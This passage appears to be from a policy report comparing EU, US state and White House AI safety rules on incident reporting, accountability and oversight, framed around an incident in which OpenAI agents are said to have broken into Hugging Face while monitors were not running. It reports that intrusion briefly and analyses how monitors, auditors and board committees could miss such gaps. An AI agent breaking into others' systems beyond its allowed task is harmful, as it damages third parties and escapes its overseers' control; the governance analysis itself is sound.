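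Companies must normally report a serious incident within two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. This period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI had evidence by 20 July that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. A company whose employees don't pass on what they have seen might report much later and still meet the deadline.

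An incident report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, and eventually the root cause. It does not have to name the manager who allowed the work to continue. OpenAI could probably complete such a report without identifying the person who approved restarting its hacking tests on 7 July. However, the Code requires companies to keep track of "key decisions" about risk and show them to the AI Office on request. A regulator could use that provision to ask for the name.

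### Who signed, and what the EU can enforce

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists signatories including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the early signatories. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance in other ways, and Euronews (2025) reported that they could expect more scrutiny.

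The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

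These fines are for breaking the Act, and the four responsibilities appear only in the Code. If a signatory made its head of research the risk monitor, it would lose its easiest way to prove compliance, but the Commission would still have to show that the company had breached the Act itself, and would need enough experts to investigate. The drafting experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI developments.

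### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and documents their governance structures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

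SB 53 requires large developers to disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It does not require companies to hire an auditor, so a company can comply by saying that no outside evaluators took part. Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, and civil penalties can reach $1 million, a small sum for a frontier lab.

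The law's whistleblower protections may do more for safety staff. According to Steptoe, another law firm, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once the employee makes an initial case, the company must prove it acted lawfully. But as the dismissals at OpenAI showed, these protections are unlikely to help someone who talked to a private safety group.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

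Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These auditors could notice that a company no longer follows its written chain of responsibility, which a published framework alone would not reveal.

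All three laws place their main duties on the company, and those duties do not include naming a responsible executive. A lab could describe its governance under SB 53 by listing committees and job titles, though outsiders would learn more even from that than from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident. Stanford Law School's gap analysis (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

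### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive reports from all of them.

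These layers resemble the EU's four responsibilities, but the Accord does not require the internal team to be independent of research. OpenAI could probably count Jain's staff as its internal team without changing whom they report to. Meta rejected the EU Code but was willing to sign the Accord.

The original document had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies and the government agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI. As of 6 December, no date had been set for the auditors to finish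 their work.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies acknowledged in the document that it might make sense to turn these steps into law, but Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress has not agreed on any.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives asking for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is right, it strengthens the case that executive pressure contributed to the incident, though it doesn't identify who approved the July restart.

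The board committee might have helped here if the employees' warnings had reached it. An outside auditor might not have helped, because the Accord has the auditor examine whether a company's controls work as intended, and OpenAI's monitors were not running on the hacking tests. An auditor who checked only the existing monitors could have approved them and missed the problem.

### How far the rules reach

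| Power | EU Code | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Mostly left to the lab, apart from required risk assessments | Left to the lab | Left to the lab |
| Allocating people and compute | "Appropriate" resources for people who manage risk | No required amount | No required amount |
| Setting pay and promotion | Incentives should discourage excessive risk | Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Not covered |
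| Stopping work or a release | Lab must reduce unacceptable risks and reassess them before release | Lab describes its own process | Lab must fix problems it finds |
| Answering for the outcome | Four responsibilities, usually assigned to posts | Lab describes its governance | Board committee receives reports |

The rules strengthen the last power most, because a company that has written down who is responsible for a risk will find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody was. But much of this may not be public. Under the EU Code, the company gives the AI Office its full framework but publishes only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risk.

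Labs' choice of research questions is hard to regulate, and governments have good reason to be cautious about trying. If a regulator had ordered labs to study sparse autoencoders in 2024, Google DeepMind's team might have had to keep working on them after the team's own experiments went badly.

The rules could even take researchers away from long-term work. The EU Code calls for a full risk assessment before each release, and usually an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months. A lab could meet these requirements by temporarily assigning alignment researchers to the work, as the hypothetical lab did for its launch. No rule described here requires it to hire separate testers.

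A regulator could oversee compute more easily than research questions, because it can ask about compute without judging the science. The AI Office could ask a signatory how much compute its risk staff requested over the past year, how much they received and who refused the rest. The Code already lists computing power among the resources that management must oversee, so asking would require no new law. The answers would probably be confidential, but an executive who expected to give them might think harder before refusing a request.
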